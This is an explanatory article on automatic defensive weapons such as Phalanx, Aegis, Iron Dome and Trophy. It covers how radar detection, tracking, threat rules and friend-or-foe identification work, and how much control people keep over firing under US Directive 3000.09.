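# Automatic defensive weapons: detecting movement, responding faster than a person can, and keeping people in control

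## What automatic defensive weapons are and what people do in them

Automatic defensive weapons are guns, missile launchers and small interceptors that a computer can aim and fire at an incoming object, based mostly on how the object moves. Armed forces use them to guard ships, bases, cities, vehicles and borders, mostly against missiles, rockets, mortar shells and drones. They are usually automated for speed. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), written for the US Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, describes the shipboard kind as a means of responding faster than any human can. People still have a role, which differs from one weapon to the next and, on many weapons, also depends on a setting that the crew can change.

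### One engagement, step by step

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the US destroyer Gravely in the Red Sea. Destroyers of this type carry missiles that can hit a cruise missile much farther out. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a defence official confirmed the episode but declined to explain why the outer defences had not stopped the missile. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, guessed that a missile skimming the waves may stay out of sight until it is close.

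The ship's Phalanx destroyed it. Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a short-range gun or missile mount that serves as the last defence against incoming weapons. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, Carl Schuster, another retired captain, estimates that the missile was flying at about 600 mph and was about four seconds from the ship when a burst of two or three seconds brought it down. Those numbers are consistent if the gun opened fire at about a mile, since a missile at that speed covers a mile in six seconds.

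Neither account gives the mode the gun was in. NavWeaps, an enthusiasts' reference site on naval weapons, describes what a Phalanx does in its automatic setting. A rotating search radar detects an object at about ten nautical miles, and the software starts a track, a running estimate of the object's position and velocity built from repeated detections. The software then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a stored minimum and maximum. An object that meets all three conditions is ranked by priority. A second radar locks on at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two. The second radar follows both the bullets and the target, and the computer adjusts the aim to bring them together. The gun fires until the target disappears from the radar or changes speed and direction so abruptly that it must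 be breaking up. It then turns to the next threat or ceases fire.

At 600 mph, a little over a minute passes between that first detection and impact. Nobody has to touch anything during that time, but the sequence starts only if someone has already turned the gun on, loaded it and set it to automatic.

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target. The engagement sequence runs from detection through tracking, classification, decision and firing to checking the result. Military writers also call it the "detect-to-engage sequence" or "kill chain", according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). An older US defence fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists nine functions for the gun, from search to cease fire, and notes that separate systems usually perform them. Phalanx combines them in a single mount.

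### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in firing a weapon. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a person on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, the weapon fires by itself and no one is placed to stop it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, insist that these phrases don't describe how intelligent the machine is. A land mine leaves people out of the loop, though its switch is very simple. They also concede that in a very short engagement, a supervisor on the loop may be unable to prevent a wrong shot and can only prevent later ones.

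The settings on the weapon correspond to these positions. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement and a person gives the order to fire. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that meets its stored rules, without approval for each shot. The Phalanx has both modes. The US Navy calls the semi-automatic one "manual", although the gun still finds the target, classes it as a threat and displays a recommendation to fire. The operator then fires, and can do so from a panel in the ship's combat information centre, well away from the gun. The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links radars and weapons, offers a similar choice for the ship as a whole. It can stop at recommending an engagement, or it can fire, jam and launch decoys automatically.

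So the same gun, with the same software, can switch between having a person in the loop and having one on the loop. Asking whether a Phalanx is an autonomous weapon is therefore not very useful unless the setting is specified. However, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023 (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*), goes by what a weapon can do once activated.

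Turning the switch is a human decision, and people make many others before it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 of a "wider loop" in which people set a machine's goals and choose when to activate it. For defensive weapons, engineers write the tests that separate threats from everything else in the sky, and operators can change the speed limits on a Phalanx by hand. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that crews generally supply air defence systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the systems use to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Commanders choose the mode, and FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a piece of US Navy teaching material, leaves automatic tracking and engagement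 to "command discretion". Commanders can choose wrongly, as when two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate Stark in 1987 while its Phalanx was on standby.

A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and define human judgement across the whole engagement process. That seems right for a close-in gun in automatic mode, because people have made nearly all the judgements by the time the radar detects anything.

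### The families of weapon

In nearly all these weapons, sensors detect and track an object, and a computer compares their measurements with stored rules. The weapons differ in what they protect and in how much time people have to respond. Accounts of what their crews do warrant some caution, because Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little public information on rules of engagement for a detailed comparison.

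Close-in guns protect a single ship from anti-ship missiles and fast, low aircraft that have got past all other defenses. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* ranks Phalanx as the most numerous of these guns, and the Dutch Goalkeeper and Russian Kashtan do the same job. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so it can fire for about twenty seconds before someone has to reload. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume, without claiming to know, that crews normally run such guns "on the loop", meaning that the operator watches and breaks off any engagement that looks wrong.

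Area air defence systems protect a much larger region. Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, can defend other ships as well as its own, and Patriot, a land-based missile system, defends places such as cities and air bases. Both fire at aircraft and missiles, often at long range. The S-400, a Russian equivalent, can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage 36 of them at once, out to 250 kilometres. Longer range gives operators more time to decide, so they can play a larger role. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve every launch and may be able to intervene at several earlier points. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Aegis crews keep the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and that the choice of mode on Patriot depends on the type of threat and how soon it will arrive.

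Rocket and mortar defences protect towns and bases from cheap weapons that arrive in numbers. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land, which determines whether it is worth an interceptor. Operators either approve launches or supervise them, depending on the threat, as they do with Patriot. The US Army's trailer-mounted version of Phalanx went to Iraq in 2005. Its ammunition destroys itself in the air so that live rounds do not fall on the base. NavWeaps reports that by 2008 a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, was crediting it with defeating 105 attacks. The land gun engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship's gun can also fire at small boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this to the greater danger to bystanders on land. Scharre and Horowitz class such counter-rocket guns as weapons with a person on the loop.

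Active protection systems, such as Russia's Arena and Israel's Trophy, guard a single vehicle, usually a tank, against rockets and anti-tank missiles. Sensors on the vehicle detect the projectile, and a launcher fires a small interceptor or a blast of pellets at it just before it hits. All 17 models in the SIPRI survey detect projectiles and choose targets without human involvement, because there is too little time for anyone to authorise the shot or even supervise it. The crew decides whether to have the system on and can shut it down. They therefore supervise it over the course of a patrol (on the loop), but in practice have no control over any given shot (out of the loop). Switching a system on can also endanger nearby soldiers or civilians, because many use explosive rounds. On an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts itself down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

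Counter-drone weapons protect ships, bases and troops against small uncrewed aircraft. They are the least settled type, and many are older weapons with new sensors. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the official fact sheet on Phalanx, lists drones, helicopters and fast boats among the current version's targets and attributes the addition to a new electro-optical sensor. The earlier design was built to detect things that fly like missiles. A drone at 100 mph needs more than a minute to cover two miles, which can give an operator time to check a camera image before giving the order. If a dozen drones arrived together, the operator would have much less time for each one.

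Sentry guns watch a perimeter with day and infrared cameras and, unlike the other weapons described here, they target people. The SIPRI survey found three models. South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech reportedly only raise an alert, after which an operator takes over, speaks a warning to the person on the screen and decides whether to shoot. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II to do everything by itself, including giving the warning. Prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company revised the gun to offer three modes, with a person in, on or out of the loop. According to the company, every user has chosen the first mode, in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire.

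### History

Boulanin and Verbruggen say the first automatic air defence system was the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Laboratory invented during the Second World War. They argue that radars and computers have improved a great deal since then, but that the operating principle has stayed the same.

Air defense began using digital computers in the 1950s. The US Air Force's SAGE network (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which began operating in 1958, used them to merge reports from many radars into tracks and work out courses for interceptors, while officers at consoles decided what to attack. The Naval Tactical Data System, which the US Navy began developing in the same decade, did similar work for a group of ships and passed tracks between them by radio. It also left the decision to shoot to people.

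Navies began to automate their defensive fire after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles on 21 October 1967. According to NavWeaps, navies had built their air defences to stop piloted aircraft and had little that could hit a small, fast, low-flying missile, which even a small country could now field. General Dynamics developed the Phalanx by automating an Army anti-aircraft gun. The prototype went aboard a US warship in 1973, full trials followed in 1977, and the carrier Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980. Aegis entered service in 1983, and the Soviet Union fielded Drozd, the first active protection system, at around the same time.

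A 1999 version of Phalanx could also target small boats. Kunstmann writes that the Navy has also used Phalanx as the basis for a missile launcher, SeaRAM, and as a platform for laser weapons. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in its 2006 war in Lebanon, though the two wars also differed in many other ways.

### How many countries have them

Two surveys give very different totals. In February 2015 Scharre and Horowitz reported that at least 30 countries operated or were developing defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode. In November 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems, and 63 of those countries had more than one type.

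The surveys counted different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of growth, and nothing suggests that the number of users tripled in under three years. SIPRI's text uses the word "automatic", but the caption of its map reads "automatic" or "semi-automatic", and the oldest model it found still in use was the S-75 Dvina, a Soviet missile system from 1957. Its figure of 89 is best read as the number of countries whose air defences can automate a large part of the engagement sequence. The number of countries that can let the machine fire by itself is probably smaller. The 2015 count of 30 included countries that were still developing such a weapon, so it gives a minimum only if those countries are subtracted.

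The other types were much rarer in 2017. The SIPRI survey lists ten countries with active protection systems, including the United States, although its authors also write that the United States had never formally acquired or fielded one. Only Israel and South Korea were producing and selling sentry guns. Later figures are available only for Phalanx, which Lendon, citing Raytheon, reported that at least 24 US allies had in 2024. That matches the 25 navies, including the US Navy, that Scharre and Horowitz's survey listed in 2015. Neither survey has a separate category for counter-drone weapons.

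## How movement is detected and turned into a decision to fire

Most of these weapons find their targets by radar, which sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure how far away things are. Most of the echoes come from hills, buildings, waves and rain, and they can be far stronger than the echo from a missile, so the radar picks out the missile by its movement rather than by the strength of its echo.

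### The Doppler shift

Suppose a radar transmits at a wavelength of 2 cm and an object flies straight towards it. Each time the object comes 1 cm closer, the radio wave's round trip gets 2 cm shorter, which is one wavelength, so the echo gains one cycle on the transmitted wave. At 300 m/s the object covers 1 cm 30,000 times a second, so the echo's frequency is 30,000 cycles a second (30 kHz) higher than the transmitted frequency. This change, called the Doppler shift, equals 2v/λ, where v is the object's speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. If the object moves away at the same speed, the frequency falls by the same amount.

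A 2 cm wave has a frequency of 15 billion cycles a second, so the shift is only two parts in a million. Radars can still measure it by comparing where in the wave's cycle successive echoes arrive. *Doppler & MTI*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course text, gives a shift of 20 kHz for the same example at a wavelength of 3 cm.

The Doppler shift depends only on the part of an object's speed that is directed along the line to the radar. If the object's path makes an angle of 60 degrees with that line, the shift is half what it would be if the object flew straight at the radar at the same speed. If the object crosses at a right angle, there is no shift. This matters little for a gun that protects only its own ship, because the missiles it has to stop fly almost straight at it. A system that protects a whole region has to deal with many objects that cross its view on the way to somewhere else, and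 these produce a smaller shift.

### What the filter removes and what it misses

Radar engineers call unwanted echoes "clutter". The simplest way to remove them is to subtract each pulse's echo from the one before, a technique called moving-target indication. A hill returns the same echo both times, so the difference is zero. A moving object's echo shifts in phase between the two pulses, so a signal remains. *MTI Radar*, a handbook chapter by Shrader and Gregers-Hansen, lists buildings, hills, trees, sea and rain among the things the technique should reject, and aircraft among those it should keep. *Radar Signal Processing* (Purdy, Blankenship and colleagues, 2000) traces MIT Lincoln Laboratory's work on the problem back to the SAGE network.

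Modern radars usually collect a batch of pulses and sort the echoes at each distance by their Doppler shift. On a plot of distance against shift, the ground forms a ridge at zero shift and moving objects appear away from it. A larger batch lets the radar distinguish smaller differences in speed and strengthens the echo relative to the noise.

A hovering drone has no overall Doppler shift, so the filter tends to remove it along with echoes from hills. The filter can also remove a slow drone along with rain, because their shifts can be the same. At a 2 cm wavelength, rain and a drone both approaching the radar at 10 m/s each give a shift of 1 kHz. Crossing objects fade for the reason given above. *μDopplerTag* (2026), which reports radar measurements of small drones, describes the main Doppler shift vanishing as a drone passes from approaching the radar to moving away, and staying very low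 while a drone zigzags.

Such radars also have "blind speeds", at which a moving object looks stationary. This happens when the object moves a whole number of half wavelengths between pulses, so its echo comes back at the same point in the cycle. The Academy's text calculates that a radar with a 3 cm wavelength and 1,000 pulses a second is blind at 15, 30 and 45 m/s, which are ordinary speeds for ground vehicles and light aircraft. At 10,000 pulses a second the lowest blind speed rises to 150 m/s, but distances become ambiguous because the echo from anything more than 15 km away returns after the next pulse has left. Since 300 m/s is still a blind speed at that rate, designers also make radars alternate between pulse rates, so that an object missed at one rate can be detected at another.

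### Thresholds and false alarms

Even with the clutter gone, the receiver's own electronics produce random noise. The radar divides its view into cells, each a combination of distance, direction and often Doppler shift, and registers a detection in any cell where the signal exceeds a threshold. The textbook *Radar System Performance Modeling* explains that noise occasionally exceeds the threshold, causing a false alarm, and that a real target's echo sometimes falls short of it, so the radar misses the target.

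A radar that separates 1,000 steps of distance, 100 directions and 10 bands of Doppler shift has a million cells. If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the radar produces about one false alarm per scan, or 3,600 an hour at one scan a second. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's lecture slides *Tracking and Parameter Estimation* (2008) treat a chance per cell of between one in 100,000 and one in a million as normal.

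A small change in the detection threshold has a large effect on the number of false alarms. For ordinary receiver noise, the chance that the power in a cell exceeds k times its average is e^(−k). A threshold of 13.8 times the average gives one chance in a million, and a threshold of 11.5 times gives one in 100,000. Lowering the threshold by a sixth therefore produces ten times as many false alarms, but the radar can detect the same object only about 5% farther away, because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance.

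Adding echoes together works much better. In another Lincoln Laboratory lecture, *Detection of Targets in Noise and Pulse Compression Techniques*, ODonnell shows that combining ten pulses in step with one another makes the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise. By the same fourth-power rule, that extends the range by nearly 80%. But the radar has to keep its beam on one patch of sky for all ten pulses, and it can't search elsewhere in the meantime.

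Another remedy is to wait for the object to appear again. A real object will have moved by the next scan, so the software has to accept a second detection anywhere in a small neighbourhood, say 100 cells. The chance that noise alone produces one there is about one in 10,000. At one scan a second, requiring this second detection reduces false alarms from one every second to about one every three hours. Requiring a third under the same rule reduces them to about one every three years. A missile at 300 m/s flies 600 metres during the two extra scans, or 2.4 km if the antenna takes four seconds to turn.

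Requiring three detections in a row also misses some real targets. An object's echo varies as it turns different surfaces toward the radar, so even a good radar may detect it on only nine scans out of ten. The chance of detecting it on three scans in a row is then 73%. Requiring only two detections in three scans raises that to 97%, but lets noise through every hour or two. ODonnell lists rules of this kind (at least M detections in N scans) among the standard ways of combining pulses.

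These calculations apply only to random noise, not to birds, waves or weather, which can return an echo on scan after scan. Radars partly deal with these echoes by setting the threshold separately for each cell, according to the average signal in the cells around it. Inside a rain cloud, the average rises and the threshold rises with it. ODonnell points out that the method fails at the edge of the cloud, because half of the surrounding cells lie in clear air and pull the average down, so the rain exceeds the threshold. Averaging the cells on each side separately and using the higher figure helps, but a second target nearby still raises the average and can suppress the detection of the first. A defence against several missiles close together has to allow for this.

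### From detections to a track

A detection gives a rough position at one moment. A radar beam one degree wide is 1,745 metres across at 100 km. According to Lincoln Laboratory's slides, a radar can locate an object to about a tenth of the beam's width by comparing the echo's strength in overlapping beams. At 100 km, that still leaves an uncertainty of about 175 metres. Tracking software improves on this by combining many detections of the same object.

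The tracking software repeatedly predicts where an object will be and corrects its estimate when the radar measures it again. Suppose the software estimates that an object is 10,000 metres away and closing at 300 m/s, and the radar scans once a second. The software predicts that the object will be at 9,700 metres on the next scan, but the radar reports it at 9,660 metres. Usually this is partly because the object is faster than estimated and partly because the measurement is off, so the software moves its estimate only part of the way towards the measurement. With a weight of one-half for position, the new estimate is 9,680 metres. With a weight of one-fifth for speed, the 40-metre gap raises the estimated speed by 8 m/s, to 308 m/s. The next prediction is therefore 9,372 metres. Engineers call this an alpha-beta filter, after the two weights. The better-known Kalman filter recalculates the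 weights at every step, according to how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are.

Before the software can correct a track, it has to determine which detection belongs to that track. It draws a search window, or gate, around the object's predicted position and looks for detections inside. A larger gate is less likely to lose an object that turns, but more likely to take in a stray detection. The longer the time between scans, the farther a turning object can get from its predicted position. An object that turns at ten times the acceleration of gravity is off by about 50 metres after one second and about 800 metres after four. Lincoln Laboratory's slides list faster updating among the advantages of radars that steer their beams electronically, the kind that Aegis and Patriot use.

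Attaching the wrong detection to a track makes the estimate drift away from the real object, according to the IEEE's *Radar tracking*. The gate can also be in the wrong place. In 1991, a clock error in a Patriot battery misplaced the gate and let a Scud missile through. If a scan produces no matching detection, the software continues the track using only its prediction, and it deletes the track after several misses in a row. Detections that match no existing track may start a new one, usually after several scans. Heavy clutter can produce so many candidates that they strain the computer.

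Radar has particular difficulty tracking low-flying objects, such as missiles that skim the waves, even after they come over the horizon. Some of the echo reaches the radar directly and some bounces off the sea or the ground first, and the mixture distorts the measured angle.

For faint objects, the radar can reverse the usual order and track before it detects. It sets the threshold low enough to let through one noise cell in a thousand, then adds up the weak echoes along every path an object might have followed over several scans. Only a path with a realistic speed and direction counts as a target. According to Lincoln Laboratory's slides, this requires more computing and a longer observation time, and a defence against missiles may not have that time.

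### The rules that pick out a threat

A track contains an object's position and velocity, which can be used to forecast how close it will pass to the ship. If an object 10 km away flies at 300 m/s in a straight line that points 5 degrees to one side of the ship, it will pass about 870 metres from the ship in 33 seconds. This closest approach is the object's current distance times the sine of the angle. The system can then ignore any object whose closest approach is beyond a set limit.

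The accuracy of the forecast depends on the accuracy of the track. A one-degree error in the heading shifts the predicted closest approach by 175 metres when the object is 10 km away, which is more than the length of a destroyer, and by 35 metres when it is 2 km away. The forecast therefore becomes reliable as the object gets near, when there is little time left to act on it.

Short-range weapons apply few rules. One of the Phalanx's rules, according to NavWeaps, tests whether an object could manoeuvre to hit the ship. Boulanin and Verbruggen instead describe it as testing whether the object will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path. The two versions can give different results for an aircraft flying past. If its present course takes it a kilometre clear of the ship, Boulanin and Verbruggen's version would treat it as harmless, but NavWeaps' version would treat it as a threat if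 it could turn and hit the ship, which it might well be able to do.

Setting a minimum speed for targets helps to exclude birds, but it also excludes slow drones unless the crew lowers it. Speed is also of limited use in telling missiles from airliners. The missile that nearly hit the destroyer Gravely in 2024 was flying at an estimated 600 mph, only slightly faster than airliners cruise.

Rockets and mortar shells allow a better test because the computer can predict where they will land. Once any motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of the flight. Ignoring the air, a rocket launched at 300 m/s and 45 degrees lands about 9.2 km away. The distance depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% error in the measured speed moves the predicted landing point by 2%, or about 185 metres, which is enough to confuse a street with the field beside it. The estimate improves as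 the track lengthens. Air resistance shortens the flight, and radars can estimate its effect from how quickly the projectile slows down. Iron Dome relies on this forecast. Systems on vehicles can run the same calculation backwards, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Israel's Trophy also works out where the shooter was. Neither calculation works on a cruise missile or a drone, which can turn at any point.

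When several objects meet the rules at once, close-in weapons generally target the one that poses the most imminent danger. The natural measure of this is time to impact, which the software calculates by dividing distance by closing speed. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not confirm how the vehicle systems rank their targets, because manufacturers and armies keep those rules secret, but they think time to impact is very likely a factor.

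### What identification friend or foe adds

None of these rules establishes whether an aircraft is friendly, so many air defence systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF). The system sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically sends a coded reply on a different frequency. RF Cafe's *IFF identification friend or foe*, an engineers' reference page, gives 1030 MHz for the challenge and 1090 MHz for the reply as a common American pair.

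Challenges come in several kinds, called modes. Civilian air traffic control uses one of them too, so airliners also answer it. Its codes are not secret, since controllers assign them and pilots enter them by hand, so a reply proves little about who is flying. The military modes use encryption. In the current one, Mode 5, each transponder waits a short random time before replying, so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. *Mark XIIA IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a last challenge, meant to prevent the shooting of friendly aircraft, that a crew can send just before it fires. This challenge can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby.

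A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An airliner has no military codes, so it can't answer an encrypted challenge. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because of battle damage, a broken transponder, or missing or wrong encryption keys, according to Military Wiki. Asia Times reports that pilots sometimes switch off their transponders so that replies won't reveal them to the enemy. It also quotes a rule of thumb that a crew needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before it can engage. The "positive hostile" has to come from another source, such as signals from a radar that only the enemy uses.

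It is hard to establish from public sources how often equipment fails. Colby (1972), in a report for Lincoln Laboratory, tested transponders on parked aircraft and found 31 of 504 dead in private and business planes, 1 of 28 in airliners and 2 of 17 in military aircraft. These numbers are more than fifty years old and the military sample is tiny, so they are weak evidence of failure rates today, but they do show that an aircraft's transponder may not be working.

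Identification can also fail on the side that sends the challenge. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* reports that Patriot and Aegis showed some deficiencies when sending the challenge in tests in the 2014 financial year. The details are in a classified assessment. The cruiser Gettysburg also had IFF problems before it shot down an American fighter in December 2024. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that IFF is uncommon on close-in weapons. A gun without it depends on its speed limits, on the zones that the crew has marked as safe to fire in, and on people keeping friendly aircraft away.

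### Other ways to detect movement

Infrared sensors detect heat, such as a missile's exhaust or the warm skin of a fast aircraft. They transmit nothing, so they don't give away their position, and they measure direction more finely than most radars. But a single infrared sensor doesn't measure distance, and fog and heavy rain absorb much of the heat. Active protection systems use radar, infrared or ultraviolet detectors, depending on the model. Ultraviolet detectors respond to the flame of a rocket motor, and there is little natural ultraviolet light near the ground to interfere.

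Ordinary cameras detect movement by comparing successive frames. Their main advantage over basic radar is that their images show an object's shape, which a learned classifier can use to categorise it. Engineers train this program on thousands of labelled images until it assigns new ones to the right category most of the time. It tends to do worse on things unlike its training images. Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. Image recognition has improved much since then, but an ordinary camera still can't see through fog.

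People who protect birds from wind turbines also have to choose between radar and cameras. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025), which describes a camera system for this purpose, notes that radar works in fog, rain and direct sunlight, but identifying a species generally takes a camera. It says that as of 2024, only one system in the world had demonstrated the range of 500 to 700 metres needed to stop a turbine in time. A drone flying at 20 m/s would cross 600 metres in 30 seconds.

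Microphones can detect the whine of a drone's propellers even when a building hides the drone from radar and cameras. But sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, and wind and traffic drown it out. The delay matters little for a drone at 20 m/s, which moves only 60 metres in that time. A missile flying towards the microphone at 600 mph covers about 800 metres, so it is only about 200 metres away when the noise it made a kilometre away arrives.

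Seismic sensors buried in the ground detect footsteps and vehicles. They suit the edge of a base or a border but are useless against anything in the air. Animals and passing lorries also set them off, so guards generally use them to point a camera at the right place, and a person or a classifier then checks the image. Perimeter radars do a similar job at longer range and can detect a person walking or crawling.

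### Telling a drone from a bird

Small drones are the hardest ordinary targets to identify. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024), a review of proposals to use mobile-phone masts as radars, reports that drones and birds can return echoes of similar size and fly at nearly the same speeds along nearly the same paths, which may cause many false alarms. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) cites experiments in which small drones and birds appeared about the same size on radar. So the speed and heading rules that work well enough for missiles are of little use for telling small drones from birds.

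Radar can distinguish a drone from a bird by the drone's propellers, which turn much faster than a bird's wings beat. The tip of a propeller blade 12 cm long, turning 100 times a second, moves at about 75 m/s. At a 2 cm wavelength, it adds Doppler shifts of up to 7.5 kHz on either side of the shift from the drone's body, and a two-bladed propeller produces 200 brief flashes a second as its blades swing through the beam. Engineers call this pattern the micro-Doppler signature. Radar can use it to detect even a hovering drone, whose body has no Doppler shift, provided that the radar does not discard everything at that spot as clutter.

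The blades' radar signature is faint because they are small and often plastic. To show it, the radar also has to separate closely spaced frequencies, which takes time. Telling apart two frequencies that differ by 100 cycles a second requires at least a hundredth of a second of continuous observation. The *Overview of Cellular ISAC* says that a sensitive enough radar should reliably tell drones from birds, but that most studies simulate the echo and nobody had yet shown that phone-network signals would perform as well as radar signals.

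In recent measurements, *μDopplerTag* recorded drones in an echo-free chamber and then outdoors. The radar signatures were clear enough in both places to suggest that a learned classifier would have a good chance of working in flight. However, all the flights stayed within the area that the radar covered. The project also concerns cooperative drones, which carry tags so that a radar can recognise them, and an attacker's drone would not carry such a tag.

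Combining sensors should help, since a bird that looks like a drone on radar doesn't sound like one. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) claims 96.1% accuracy and a 3.2% false-alarm rate for a system that combines radio signals, flight tracks and sound and produces a result in 142 milliseconds. Those figures come from three public collections of recordings that other people made separately, so the test never gave the system simultaneous data from all its sensors on one real drone. Field trials with Rwanda's civil aviation authority were still under way. Even if the false-alarm rate is the same outdoors, a site where the sensors detect 1,000 harmless objects a day would get about 32 false alarms daily, and nearly every alarm would be false where attacks are rare.

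Camera-based detection depends on the quality of the classifier. In simulations for *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a cheap AI model mistook some bird-shaped drones for birds, while a stronger model recognised them as drones. These results cannot be compared with the others to find the best method, because each team chose its own targets, distances and weather. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* describes the same problem with bird detectors, which have no standard test.

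### What movement leaves unknown

A good track shows that something is coming, how fast, and where it will be in a few seconds if it doesn't turn, but not whose it is or why it is there. An aircraft returning to its carrier flies a path that ends at the ship, just as an attacking aircraft would. A hobbyist's drone that has drifted over a base out of control could have the same track as a drone sent to spy.

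How reliably movement indicates an attack depends on the target. Nothing harmless follows the path of a mortar shell into a base, so the movement of a shell or rocket comes close to proving an attack, though it doesn't identify the attacker. Sea-skimming missiles are nearly as distinctive. Crewed aircraft and small drones are less distinctive because civilians and friendly forces also fly them, at the same speeds and sometimes on the same courses. The same stored rules are therefore much safer on a weapon that fires only at projectiles than on one that also fires at aircraft.

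## The case for letting the machine fire

The case for automatic fire is strongest when an attack can be over in seconds. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that a person who must approve each shot slows the defence, even if they only accept the machine's recommendation. When several missiles arrive together, some faster than sound, that delay may let one through. The essay argues that a person on the loop, who supervises the system and can step in to stop it, is little better, because they can't follow everything it does in a busy engagement and will often try to stop it too late. A force that allows only these two arrangements therefore risks either responding too slowly to protect its own people or letting the system attack something it shouldn't.

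In the essay, this argument applies only to engagements where time is short. The operator of an ordinary drone strike has minutes or hours to decide, and the essay's position is that such strikes must have a person in the loop.

The case also depends on what these weapons shoot at. A missile, rocket, mortar shell or drone has nobody on board, so destroying one by mistake does not in itself kill anyone, though falling debris and rounds that miss can still hurt people. This argument doesn't apply to the helicopters, fast boats and other crewed craft that some of these weapons can also attack.

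Holding fire can also cost lives. The 1987 attack on the frigate Stark killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx was on standby and had no chance of stopping the missiles, though nobody can know whether it would have stopped them if it had been active. Requiring approval for every shot will prevent some mistaken engagements but will also let through some missiles that an automatic gun would have hit, and a fair comparison has to count both. The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reflects this view. It calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, which it distinguishes from seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

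### Starting the loop

If a person can't decide usefully in the last few seconds, they have to decide earlier. The essay on The Cove calls this "human-starts-the-loop" and illustrates it with a land mine. One person designs the mine to go off under a certain weight, another chooses where to bury it, and after that it works without anyone. The essay treats Patriot, Aegis and close-in guns the same way, and its idea is close to the "wider loop" that Heyns described in 2013. People who start the loop can also be on it, since a crew can start an automatic gun and then watch it. The phrase is about when people exercise most of their judgement.

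Aegis crews are the essay's main example of doing this well. Before they deploy, they set the conditions for automatic engagement based on where the ship is going. A ship in the confined waters of the Persian Gulf needs different settings from one far out in the Pacific, and the Pacific settings must change if the ship moves closer to China's coast. The crew still monitors the system and will step in if it seems to malfunction. But they know they may be too slow, so they have a strong reason to get the settings right beforehand. The essay also recommends training operators to decide when to switch to automatic mode and to recognize changes that should make them switch back.

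Mines are a poor model for automatic defensive guns because a mine can stay active for months with nobody watching it, whereas a crew can turn off a gun. Both versions of the Pentagon directive requiring human judgement also exclude mines, although the essay presents American smart sea mines as complying with it.

### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The main official statement of the case is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2012 and 2023 versions both require weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on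 the circumstances. Those circumstances include the time available, so the phrase can be read to include judgement that people exercised in advance.

The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that also has a semi-autonomous mode still counts. Before formal development begins, such a weapon normally needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It must get approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

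The Department of Defense exempts certain weapons from both rounds of review, including those "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one. The directive's glossary defines neither kind of attack, so it gives no time threshold for calling an attack time-critical.

To qualify, the weapon must defend either an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. It may select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. An operator must also supervise it, which the directive defines as being able to intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

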